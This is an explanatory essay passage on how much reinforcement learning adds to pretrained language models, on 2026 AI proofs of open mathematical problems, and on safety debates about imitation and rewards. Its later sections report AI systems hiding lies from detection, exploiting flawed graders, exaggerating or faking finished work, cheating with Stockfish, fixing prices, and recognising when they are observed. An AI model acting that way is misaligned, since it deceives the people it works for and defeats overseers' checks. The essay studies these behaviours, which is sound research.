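R1-Zero's base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 44 trillion bits at 3 bits per token. The reinforcement stage used about 5.3 million answers, so the correctness rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, less than one eight-millionth as much.

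In 2026, some AI safety researchers used these estimates to argue that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, and they drew conclusions about safety from this. Even if half of all training computation went to RLVR, they argued, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. They also compared how much each stage raises the chance of success at a task. Suppose random text would accomplish the task once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, the base model once in 1,000, and the model after RLVR 90% of the time. Imitation then doubled the chance of success about 322 times, and reinforcement learning doubled it about ten more times, which made the model useful.

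Reinforcement learning's share depends on the task. In the 20-step example, it accounts for about 65 doublings instead of ten. But random text would also be far less likely to solve such a long problem, so imitation would still account for most of the doublings by this count.

### Why a few bits can matter

The main objection is that some bits of information matter more than others. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is trivia, such as the name of a bakery's best-known pastry, that has no bearing on how well the model reasons. A goal or a general method for solving problems may take very little information to specify. For example, a programmer can write a complete reinforcement learning algorithm in a few hundred lines.

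*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) builds on this to explain why RLVR works so fast. Models often improve noticeably within ten steps of reinforcement learning, while ten steps of pretraining achieve nothing comparable. The paper proposes that this is because the pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts every word, and most words have little to do with whether a task succeeds, whereas the reward's single bit records whether it did.

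The essay's best evidence is a comparison between reinforcement learning and training a model to imitate its own successful answers. Imitation also learns only from attempts that worked, and it receives a signal on every token, so by the information argument it should win easily. In practice it does worse. The comparison is imperfect because reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which a model never learns to do by imitating only its successes.

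This explanation, which the essay labels speculative, keeps an important part of the original argument. A few well-targeted bits of information can make a small, very precise change to a model, but they can't teach it a language from nothing. They work only if the base model is already close to succeeding. That is why developers increasingly rely on mid-training before the rewards begin. It would also explain why AlphaGo Zero and similar programs, which had to learn everything from rewards, needed millions of games.

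Critics of the information argument also point to how much developers spend on reinforcement learning. One guess in the 2026 discussion was about 20% of training computation, though nobody outside the companies knows. If reinforcement learning contributed as little as 0.01%, the critics argue, developers would be wasting a great deal of money. Defenders agree that the spending is worthwhile but deny that this counts against the information argument. A company compares how much the next hour of computing would add under each method, not how much each method has contributed in total. Pretraining has steeply diminishing returns. On a common estimate, ten times as much computing removes only about 11% of the error that further training could still remove. A small change that makes a model much better at paid work can easily be worth more.

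So the information count is a good guide to where a model's knowledge comes from, but not to how much its behaviour can change. The Oxford Martin essay accepts much of this, stressing that its figures are upper limits on what a model could learn and that a bit of information about whether the model succeeded is nearly always more relevant than one about the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Reinforcement learning can carry a system far past human ability in a narrow area, as it did in Go, but pretraining taught models thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically aimed at. The essay predicts that as developers rely more on rewards, models will gain fewer unplanned abilities outside the areas they are trained in.

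### Evidence from small models

Almost none of these experiments used a model near the frontier. R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, but Wen and colleagues note that most RLVR studies stop at 32 billion because the training is so expensive. That was also the largest size Yue and colleagues tested. Chen and colleagues used one model with 7 billion parameters, Cai and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion, and ProRL used one with 1.5 billion.

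The training was also short. The longest run Yue and colleagues did themselves sampled about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero's training did. They left open whether more training could extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

Scale could shift the balance either way. A larger base model has more rare successes to reinforce, so more of its improvement might come from existing skills. It also gets individual steps right more often, so training can teach it longer chains of reasoning. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning failed on small models and worked on large ones, so results from small models may understate what the method can do. Repeating Yue and colleagues' comparison on a frontier model would require sampling it thousands of times before and after reinforcement learning, and for closed models only the developers have both versions.

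## Results beyond the best human work, 2025 to 2026

Most experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities have used small models and problems that people had already solved. In 2026, much larger models surpassed their demonstrators in the strictest sense, by proving mathematical statements that nobody had been able to prove. The developers have disclosed little about how they trained these models, but more is public about AlphaProof, an earlier and weaker system from Google DeepMind.

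### AlphaProof and the Lean proof checker

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can check proofs automatically. A mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Someone still has to confirm that the code states the intended theorem, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

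Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, describe how AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs:

1. A network learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It then imitated about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Lean's main library of theorems.
3. Reinforcement learning followed, on about 80 million formal statements.

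The statements came from about 1 million problems in ordinary language. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that a translation system based on Google's Gemini model turned each problem into an average of 80 Lean versions. In the last stage, AlphaProof worked much as AlphaZero does in board games. The network proposed steps, a search explored where they led, and Lean checked any complete proof. Training then made the network more likely to propose the steps used in successful proofs. People had supplied the problems, but the system had to find the Lean proofs itself. Even mistranslated problems were useful practice, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the altered statements.

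DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. People translated the six problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a combined score of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

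The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas DeepMind's result took several days of computation (Science Media Centre Spain, *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, 2025). AlphaProof used part of that time for more reinforcement learning. For the hardest problems, it generated many variants and trained on them to get better at solving the original.

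AlphaProof did better than most contestants in a very strong field, but not better than the best, and the organisers already had solutions to every problem.

### Three open problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls expecting in January that a proof would take another 10 to 20 years.

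On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two similar-looking quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two matrix, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc (NDTV, *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*). The determinant of a large matrix is easy to calculate with shortcuts. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix.

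Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released the proof on November 20. The problem had been open for 167 years. The hypothesis states that the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood family, all lie on one line. The positions of those zeros govern how the prime numbers depart from their average spacing. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others soon cut it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000.

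Lean has accepted all three results. The models can't have copied the proofs from people, because no person had written one.

### How new the methods were

A model could prove an open conjecture by combining known ideas in a new way or by inventing something. The clearest testimony for invention concerns the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes at length from messages by Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. Moshkovitz wrote that the new proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code". In this field, a code is a redundant way of writing down a solution that lets someone catch most errors by reading only a few symbols. Earlier work relied on the long code and the short code, but the new proof uses neither and builds its code recursively.

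Moshkovitz knew the earlier attempts well and was otherwise scathing about the paper, so her remark is more convincing than praise from an outsider. She also suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

The results in the release varied in novelty. One was a faster method of multiplying matrices, which Aaronson describes as completely different from the approach behind the previous record. Another result, on whether any quantum operation can be carried out efficiently with the help of a suitable oracle, was the opposite of what most experts had expected. Human researchers had already been getting close to solving a third problem, about the limits of shallow quantum circuits.

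The two companies' proofs of VP ≠ VNP differ in parts of their approach, but several of the autumn's results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions). According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), this suggests that the models are producing general tools as well as single proofs. Aaronson responded that, for the first time, a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. Varun Kanade of Oxford thought that problem would probably still need new approaches, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*.

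The method behind the Riemann proof is harder to assess because Alpöge released it as code without a readable explanation. The Fields medallist James Maynard said it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that it doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude, so the result is the joint work of a person and a model.

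None of this testimony shows whether reinforcement learning created new abilities. Even if a construction looks alien as a whole, the base model might have taken each of its steps fairly often, as in the 20-step problem discussed earlier. A developer could check this by calculating the probability that the base model gives to each step of the finished proof, but nobody has published such a calculation.

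### What the laboratories disclose

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups of results. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, most with a single standard prompt that told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

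Three hours is too little time for a million complete attempts at a hard proof, so most of these solutions can't have been one-in-a-million successes for the trained model. A month earlier, OpenAI had spent far more on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Search on that scale may have been essential for Navier–Stokes, but it doesn't explain the October results, nearly all of which came from one agent answering one prompt.

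These disclosures describe how the model worked on the problems, but not how OpenAI trained it. They leave out how much reinforcement learning and what kinds of reward OpenAI used, and whether Lean checked proofs during training or only afterwards. In September, OpenAI said an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. This suggests the ability appeared quickly, but doesn't show which kind of training produced it.

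### The record of pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques developers apply to a model are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from imitation pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. In support, he published measurements of how well OpenAI's base models predict a fixed set of the company's code that they had not seen in training.

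The measure is log-perplexity, the behaviour cloning loss averaged over tokens. If this average is L, then e^(−L) is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens that actually come next.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open problems | 0.76 | 47% |

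Small differences accumulate over a long text. A drop of 0.15 per token makes a 1,000-token file about 10⁶⁵ times as probable.

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. Pachocki says that groundbreaking results began once the company moved to the model at about 0.76, and he expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

Prediction has also begun to improve much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

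The cause of the acceleration is disputed. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and spending on computing, and only partly to AI doing the work, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. Some of the curve's shape could also come from the measurement, since the set of test code is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4.

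### Dividing the credit

The same record is good evidence for reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi points out that log-perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, OpenAI's models went from answering directly to reasoning at length, and became far better at mathematics and programming. If their base models were about equally good at prediction, most of the improvement must have come from later training and from giving models more time to think. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges as one of the measure's weaknesses that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

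In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's rate of progress on a combined index of benchmark scores roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. He suggests that Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning later. This is a guess from sparse data, and others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI tools that help with the research.

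Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also describes the stages differently from Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own falling loss curve but wrote that reinforcement learning "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code. Giving the same reinforcement learning to an old base model and a new one could decide between the two descriptions, but neither company has published that experiment. The model with a loss of 0.76 differed from its predecessors in more than its pretraining, and Zvi doubts that the lower loss alone caused the advance in mathematics.

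Even that experiment might not yield a percentage for each stage, because their effects multiply. In the earlier example, a base model that got each of a proof's 20 steps right half the time completed the proof about once in a million attempts. If better pretraining raises its success rate at each step to 70%, it completes the proof about once in 1,250 attempts. A training run that samples tens of thousands of answers to problems this hard would then produce some successes, which reinforcement learning might turn into a reliable skill. With the weaker base model, the same run would probably produce no successes to reinforce.

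The history of the two curves fits this picture. From 2023 to 2025, reinforcement learning made models much better while prediction barely improved, but the models did not solve many famous open problems. They started to do so when a much better base model also went through reinforcement learning. This is a single case, though, and OpenAI probably improved its reinforcement learning in the same period.

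### Work that is hard to check

The same generation of models seems to do much less well at ordinary work, where there is often no program to check the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do because their designers need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. He cites data from OpenAI and Google in which the tasks that models complete in real work are much shorter than benchmark-based forecasts imply. He finds that the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete in internal use with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts projected.

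These figures compare models with ambitious forecasts, not with human experts. Some of the forecasts implied that within a year models would complete tasks that take people years. Naam also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which he says has not released comparably detailed figures.

Results in physics are mixed. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have also failed to find one for decades, so this shows only that the models' success with other famous open problems does not yet extend to this one.

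### Whether superhuman results follow the checker

These results fit the rule that models surpass the best humans where a program can check the answer and fall short elsewhere. Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era?* states a version of this rule, tying the ability of AI systems to whether a question has an easily quantifiable correct answer. A plausible explanation is that a reliable checker lets training reward an answer that no demonstrator would have given. When the reward comes from people's opinions, an answer gets no extra reward for being better than the raters can recognise.

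OpenAI's mathematics papers allow a comparison between proving and explaining that holds the model and the subject fixed, unlike a comparison between benchmarks and everyday work. The model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, but explained the proof so badly that Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The citations were often irrelevant, and the paper relied on earlier work without explaining why it applied. Lean can reject invalid steps but can't check whether the writing is clear. However, according to Gasarch's post, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the paper and got one. Part of the problem may be that OpenAI's prompt asked for a solution and not for good exposition.

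A checker is not enough, though, because a system has to reach a success before it can be rewarded for one. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, points out that the model solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, and that none of the October results brought P versus NP any closer to resolution. Proofs of the unsolved problems would have been just as checkable as the proofs the model found. AlphaProof failed at combinatorics with the same checker that helped it in algebra, and AlphaStar never overtook the best StarCraft professionals even though every game had a clear winner.

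Besides lacking a checker, everyday work differs from proving theorems in the context it requires. A theorem is a short, self-contained statement surrounded by decades of published work. An assignment at a research group depends on what colleagues already know, what the reader needs and which of many possible findings matter, and little of that may be written down. Models might do poorly on such work even with a perfect grader. Experiments that vary only the quality of the checker would show how much of any poor performance is due to the checker rather than the missing context. OpenAI is already trying to extend reinforcement learning to longer tasks and to areas without easy verification, as Pachocki explains in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*.

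The pattern also partly reflects what people can confirm. With Lean, they can confirm within days that a model has done something no human had done. In physics, it takes an experiment to choose between theories that are equally consistent on paper. New concepts can take longer still to confirm. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the maker of popular mathematics videos, Patel discusses breakthroughs that took mathematicians up to a century to verify. If a model had a better idea than any expert about which research to pursue, experts might not recognise it.

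## What remains of the safety argument, 2025 to 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 show that language models can exceed the ability cap in at least one field, but they do not settle whether the conduct limit holds. Some AI safety researchers expect heavy reinforcement learning to erode that limit, while others expect conduct to stay roughly human because most of what a model learns still comes from human text. A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would rather not depend on imitation and proposes building predictors that have no goals.

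### Why rewards might wear away human conduct

In February 2026, a researcher made a pessimistic argument on AI safety forums that starts from the question of how an AI system could do something as hard as founding a company and running it for years. Random actions would almost never succeed, so something has to pick out the ones that do. The researcher knew of only two methods strong enough: imitating people, and searching for actions that bring about a chosen result, as reinforcement learning and planning algorithms do.

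Reinforcement learning favors whatever behavior scores well, which might include drugging users if the goal is to make them happy. In practice, a penalty for lying penalizes only detected lies. If a lie adds one point and detection subtracts ten, a model raises its expected reward by lying whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. It can therefore score better by learning to hide its lies instead of learning to be honest. The researcher expected such training to produce ruthless systems, which treat people well only while this serves their goals. Imitation doesn't have the same tendency, since most people aren't ruthless.

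On this view, though, imitation alone can't take AI very far. People have much the same brains as their ancestors in 30,000 BC, yet over the generations they invented writing, science and industry with no one to copy. If millions of language models were sealed in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, they would have to keep learning from their own ideas to make similar progress. Mistakes would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right, so they would have to keep ideas based on whether they worked. That would bring back the search for results.

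Each round of such learning would reduce the influence of human text on the model. If every round displaced 1% of the remaining influence, 37% would be left after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. These figures are only an illustration. Nobody knows how quickly good conduct would fade, or whether it would follow such a simple pattern.

Reward hacking could erode good conduct much sooner, because it requires only a gap between what the grader rewards and what people want, not centuries of independent discovery.

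### Copying a player without copying how it improves

One reply to the dilution argument is that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too, without any rewards. The researcher who made the argument had already answered this in a 2025 forum exchange, using the example of AlphaZero. A network can easily copy AlphaZero as it is at one moment by learning to predict its moves, but it is harder to copy the process by which AlphaZero improves.

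As a test, the researcher proposed training a network on snapshots of AlphaZero's chess, from its first random games up to an Elo rating of 2,500 (grandmaster level), then freezing the network's weights and having it continue the trend to 3,500. A player rated 3,500 would score about 99.7% against one rated 2,500. AlphaZero reached 3,500 by playing millions more games, searching ahead in each and adjusting its weights afterward. The researcher was confident that a frozen network could not reproduce all of that internally, and thought a person's progress from confusion to expertise over several years was equally hard to copy.

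Another participant sketched how a language model might do AlphaZero's kind of search in Go. A board has 361 points, so a position with an estimated value for each point takes about 722 tokens. Looking at 14 moves and 14 replies to each gives 210 positions, or roughly 150,000 tokens, which fit within the 200,000-token context window of a leading model in 2025. The model could then correct its first estimates and train on the corrections.

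The researcher did not dispute the sketch, but a model that trains on the results of its own search is no longer only imitating. Its behaviour then depends on what the new training rewards. If an agent learns Pac-Man from people who never eat the ghosts, and then trains to maximise its score, it will soon start eating them because they are worth points.

Imitation's defender thought better imitators would eventually pass the chess test if they could play about as many games as AlphaZero did. Neither side had tested this. If the researcher is right, Cohen and Hutter's argument that pure imitation is probably safe doesn't cover systems capable of open-ended discovery, because nobody could build those by imitation alone.

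The same researcher also doubts that language models will ever make discoveries of this kind, with or without rewards, and has described AI-written proofs as small additions that mathematicians can follow using concepts they already have. That description doesn't fit the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture well, because the proof's central construction was new even to an expert on the problem. But single proofs don't show what would happen if models built on their own discoveries for decades.

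### Whether people are a counterexample

People pursue goals over many years, and most are not ruthless. The researcher attributes this to social instincts, which evolution gave people through an unusual set of internal rewards that nobody yet knows how to write for an AI. People who lack those instincts can still be highly competent, so competence alone doesn't produce kindness.

One commenter thought the instincts needed no special explanation, because people who seemed like good allies did better. The commenter argued that similar pressure should work on AI, since developers can watch everything a model does and repeat the same situation with small changes, which they can't do with a person. In the earlier example, honesty becomes the better policy once the chance of detection rises above 10%. The researcher replied that a sufficiently capable system would recognise when it was being watched.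 The researcher added that keeping up a pretence is easier than it sounds, since people switch effortlessly between discussing a television character and discussing the actor.

Developers could also pause reinforcement learning regularly to train the model in good character. The researcher objected that this works only while the model stays close to human text. If everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" had then told a lie, training a model to describe itself as honest would make it lie. The further reinforcement learning moves a model from the patterns of human writing, the less character training can rely on them. Using a fixed copy of an older model as the judge would avoid that problem, but the new model might learn to fool it.

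One participant was not convinced and put the chance that character training would hold at more than 50%, but was less confident that it would hold for systems far more capable than people.

### How much of a present model is still human

The researcher who made the dilution argument is fairly relaxed about the character of present language models, believing that their abilities and conduct still come mostly from imitation. One reason for this belief is the information-content argument. Another is that models still reason in readable language. A reward for the final answer gives no credit for readable reasoning, so if rewards had shaped most of the model, its reasoning should have drifted toward apparently random tokens.

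The way models misbehave is further evidence. Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, was reportedly trained without reinforcement learning, and it misbehaved in a recognisably human way. Later models, which had more reinforcement learning, more often misbehave by relentlessly pursuing the assigned goal.

Readable reasoning is weaker evidence than it appears. These models store intermediate results in language, so they may keep using it whatever else changes. The text can also leave out the considerations that determined the answer. Because a goal takes little information to specify, a model could keep nearly everything it learned from people and still acquire a different goal.

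The range of human text is also a problem because it includes writing by cruel and deceitful people and stories about hostile machines. Reinforcement fine-tuning might combine and exaggerate those patterns into something unlike any single writer.

The researcher draws a worrying conclusion from the same reading. If reinforcement learning has already caused visible misconduct while contributing so little, using much more of it should cause much more misconduct.

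### Training as the choice of a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, give a more hopeful account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a base model learns to write many characters, as a novelist does, and that later training settles on one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

A calculation shows the idea. Say the model starts out 99% sure that the Assistant is a competent, honest helper and gives 1% to a malicious one. Training now shows the Assistant slipping a security flaw into someone's code without being asked. An honest helper might do this once in 1,000 times and a malicious one half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the malicious character rises from 1% to

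(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%

If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps to teach a class, both characters would have been about equally likely to write it, and the probability would have stayed near 1%.

Models fine-tuned to write insecure code in reply to simple requests began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, a result researchers call emergent misalignment. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this method, called inoculation prompting, to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

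Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. Researchers studying emergent misalignment in GPT-4o found an internal feature that strongly controlled it. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Fine-tuning had apparently amplified something the model had already learned from people, rather than creating malice from scratch.

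If this account is right, a model's misconduct should take familiar forms, such as acts of ambition or resentment, and auditors would know what to look for. But familiar misconduct can still be serious. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with competing sellers and lied in negotiations. People do both, so even an intact conduct limit would not rule them out.

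Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a text in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide whether to request a harmless probability exercise or a plan for a mass poisoning. The model wrote that the coin landed on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1% of the time. The base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The model was writing the user's words, so the preference for the harmless task had spread beyond the Assistant's own lines.

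They also describe how a model could acquire an aim that none of its characters has. For example, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn a simple rule that switches to a different character whenever a user seems bored. Every character would sound human, but the system as a whole would pursue engagement.

More reinforcement learning gives such mechanisms more chances to form, and Marks and colleagues expect that greatly expanding it could weaken their account. Their impression was that the account remained about as useful through 2025, even though developers substantially expanded reinforcement learning that year. They work with the models, but they formed this judgement informally and did not measure it.

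### Characters more capable than any person

A forum critic of the persona approach expected it to fail for superintelligence even if training does select a character. The critic argued that human text contains no examples of a kind and wise being far more intelligent than people, so there is no such character to select. Reinforcement learning would have to construct one, and nothing guarantees that that character's values would develop as a person's would.

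The critic's supporting argument is that training would shift influence toward parts of the network that learned little from people. Suppose a model usually reasons about as well as a person with an IQ of 160, but some of its attempts look more like 120 and others like 200. Rewards favour the best attempts, while the parts that learned to predict people should contribute most to the ordinary ones, because human text has plenty of reasoning at that level and practically none at 200. Nobody has measured whether this shift happens.

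Others replied that the parts of a network that solve problems need not carry goals. Getting better at algebra doesn't give a model a view about how the world should be, and training mostly rewards the model for doing what the user asked. A model with a kind character might therefore keep its values as it becomes more skilled. In the critic's example, a robot making coffee finds a baby in the way. A kind character affects which plans the model thinks of and which it rejects, so a more skilful planner could still reject the plan that hurts the baby.

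Some suggested training on fiction about benevolent superintelligence. The critic answered that humans write this fiction, so it can show a model how people imagine a superintelligence but not how one would think. Fiction may still help with ordinary conduct. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of malign AI made it behave worse.

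The critique gives good reason not to assume that a character will survive training far beyond human ability. But, as one respondent complained, it doesn't show that the character will be lost. People who found a way to increase their own intelligence would face a similar difficulty, since they would have no superintelligent examples to follow either.

### What the models of 2026 do

Both sides can find support in how models behave. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that exaggerate what they have done, leave out problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. This happens mostly on large or difficult tasks. The account is based on its writer's experience and gives no measured rates.

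Someone who expects rewards to erode good conduct would predict that models learn to hide unfinished work, because training reinforces work that only looks finished when the grader can't tell the difference. But people who fear a bad review also hide unfinished work, so the behaviour already appears in human text.

A reader of the Redwood Research post asked whether the behavior it described was misconduct, since a model may be unable to tell that its work is incomplete. One test is to show the work to a fresh copy of the model and ask what is missing. If the copy finds the gaps easily, the original model could probably have found them too. Another reader pointed to cases that are harder to excuse. Agents in AI Village, a public project, had marked hacking exercises as completed without doing them, and had used the chess program Stockfish in a tournament meant to test their own play.

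In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to exploit flawed graders in programming tasks during reinforcement learning went on to more serious misconduct in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that exploiting the graders was acceptable reduced this misconduct.

Neither view fully explains that result. The model learned to cheat because cheating earned reward, as the pessimists would expect. But the spread of the cheating looks more like a change of character, because a system that simply pursued reward would have had no reason to misbehave where there was none, and rewording the prompt should not have made much difference. Inoculation is also a limited remedy, because it changes what the cheating implies about the model's character but doesn't stop the model from learning to cheat.

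### Keeping the limits on purpose

Developers could try to keep a model within human limits by using less reinforcement learning. One proposal is to have a rater label a large collection of examples as acceptable or unacceptable, train a model to predict both kinds along with their labels, and then prompt it only for acceptable ones. If a fraction q of the examples is labeled acceptable, prompting with that label multiplies the probability of any example that has it by 1/q. With q at 10%, a trick that fools the rater and occurs once in a million examples would occur once in 100,000, whereas reinforcement learning could make it routine.

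By the same arithmetic, a brilliant solution that occurs once in a million examples becomes only ten times as common. As an opponent of the proposal pointed out, nobody can collect examples of a business plan or scientific theory that no one has thought of yet.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues (2025) reject imitation as well as rewards. People have goals, sometimes deceive, and want to preserve themselves, so a model that imitates them may do the same. The researchers also doubt that imitation would limit a model's ability, because a model learns from almost everyone's writing and can use tools, search quickly and run as many cooperating copies. A year earlier, Cohen and Hutter had argued that imitation is probably safe.

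Their alternative, Scientist AI, would explain what people write instead of imitating it. Its training data would record that a company said its product was safe, but leave open whether it was. The system would weigh possible explanations for the statement, including that it is true and that the company wanted sales, and give a probability that the product is safe. A language model asked whether the product is safe may instead produce what a person would probably say.

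Several features are meant to stop the predictor from acquiring goals of its own:

- Its training depends on a fixed set of data, so it never learns from the effects of its answers on the world.
- It keeps no memory from one question to the next.
- Users can ask what would happen if nobody ever read the answer, which removes any benefit from a self-fulfilling prediction.
- Longer explanations start with less probability. A hidden agenda that takes ten extra bits to describe makes an explanation 1,024 times less likely at the outset.

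The predictor could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms before the patch is installed. A later version of the design blocks an action if it raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold compared with doing nothing. If doing nothing carries a 0.1% risk, an action with a 0.2% risk raises the log-odds by 0.7, and one with a 1% risk raises them by 2.3. A threshold of 1 would allow only the first action.

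### How strong the guarantee is

That later version comes with a theorem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider all the predictors that training might produce and group them by how well they fit the training objective. They then bound the probability of ending up with a dangerous one:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

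They expect R to be tiny because a serious plot would need many coordinated errors. The predictor would have to underestimate the danger of one step after another while answering other questions normally. They expect C to stay small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so they see no reason it would favor the dangerous ones.

Most of the safety case depends on those two expectations, and the theorem doesn't give a value for either number. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents built on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the data might contain too little information for even an ideal reasoner to recognise some hazards. They specify what the data labelling must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

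The design addresses one weakness that Cohen and others found in the KL penalty. The penalty keeps a policy close to an imitator, but the imitator might itself assign too much probability to harmful acts. A predictor of harm doesn't have to act like a person, so nobody needs to know what a person would do in an unprecedented situation. But it must still predict the consequences correctly, which may be just as hard in such a situation.

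### What it would cost, and who would pay

A developer that gave up reinforcement learning would lose a lot of performance, as the gap between R1-Zero and its base model shows. It could recover much of that performance by distilling a rival's model, but might also copy that model's undesirable behaviors.

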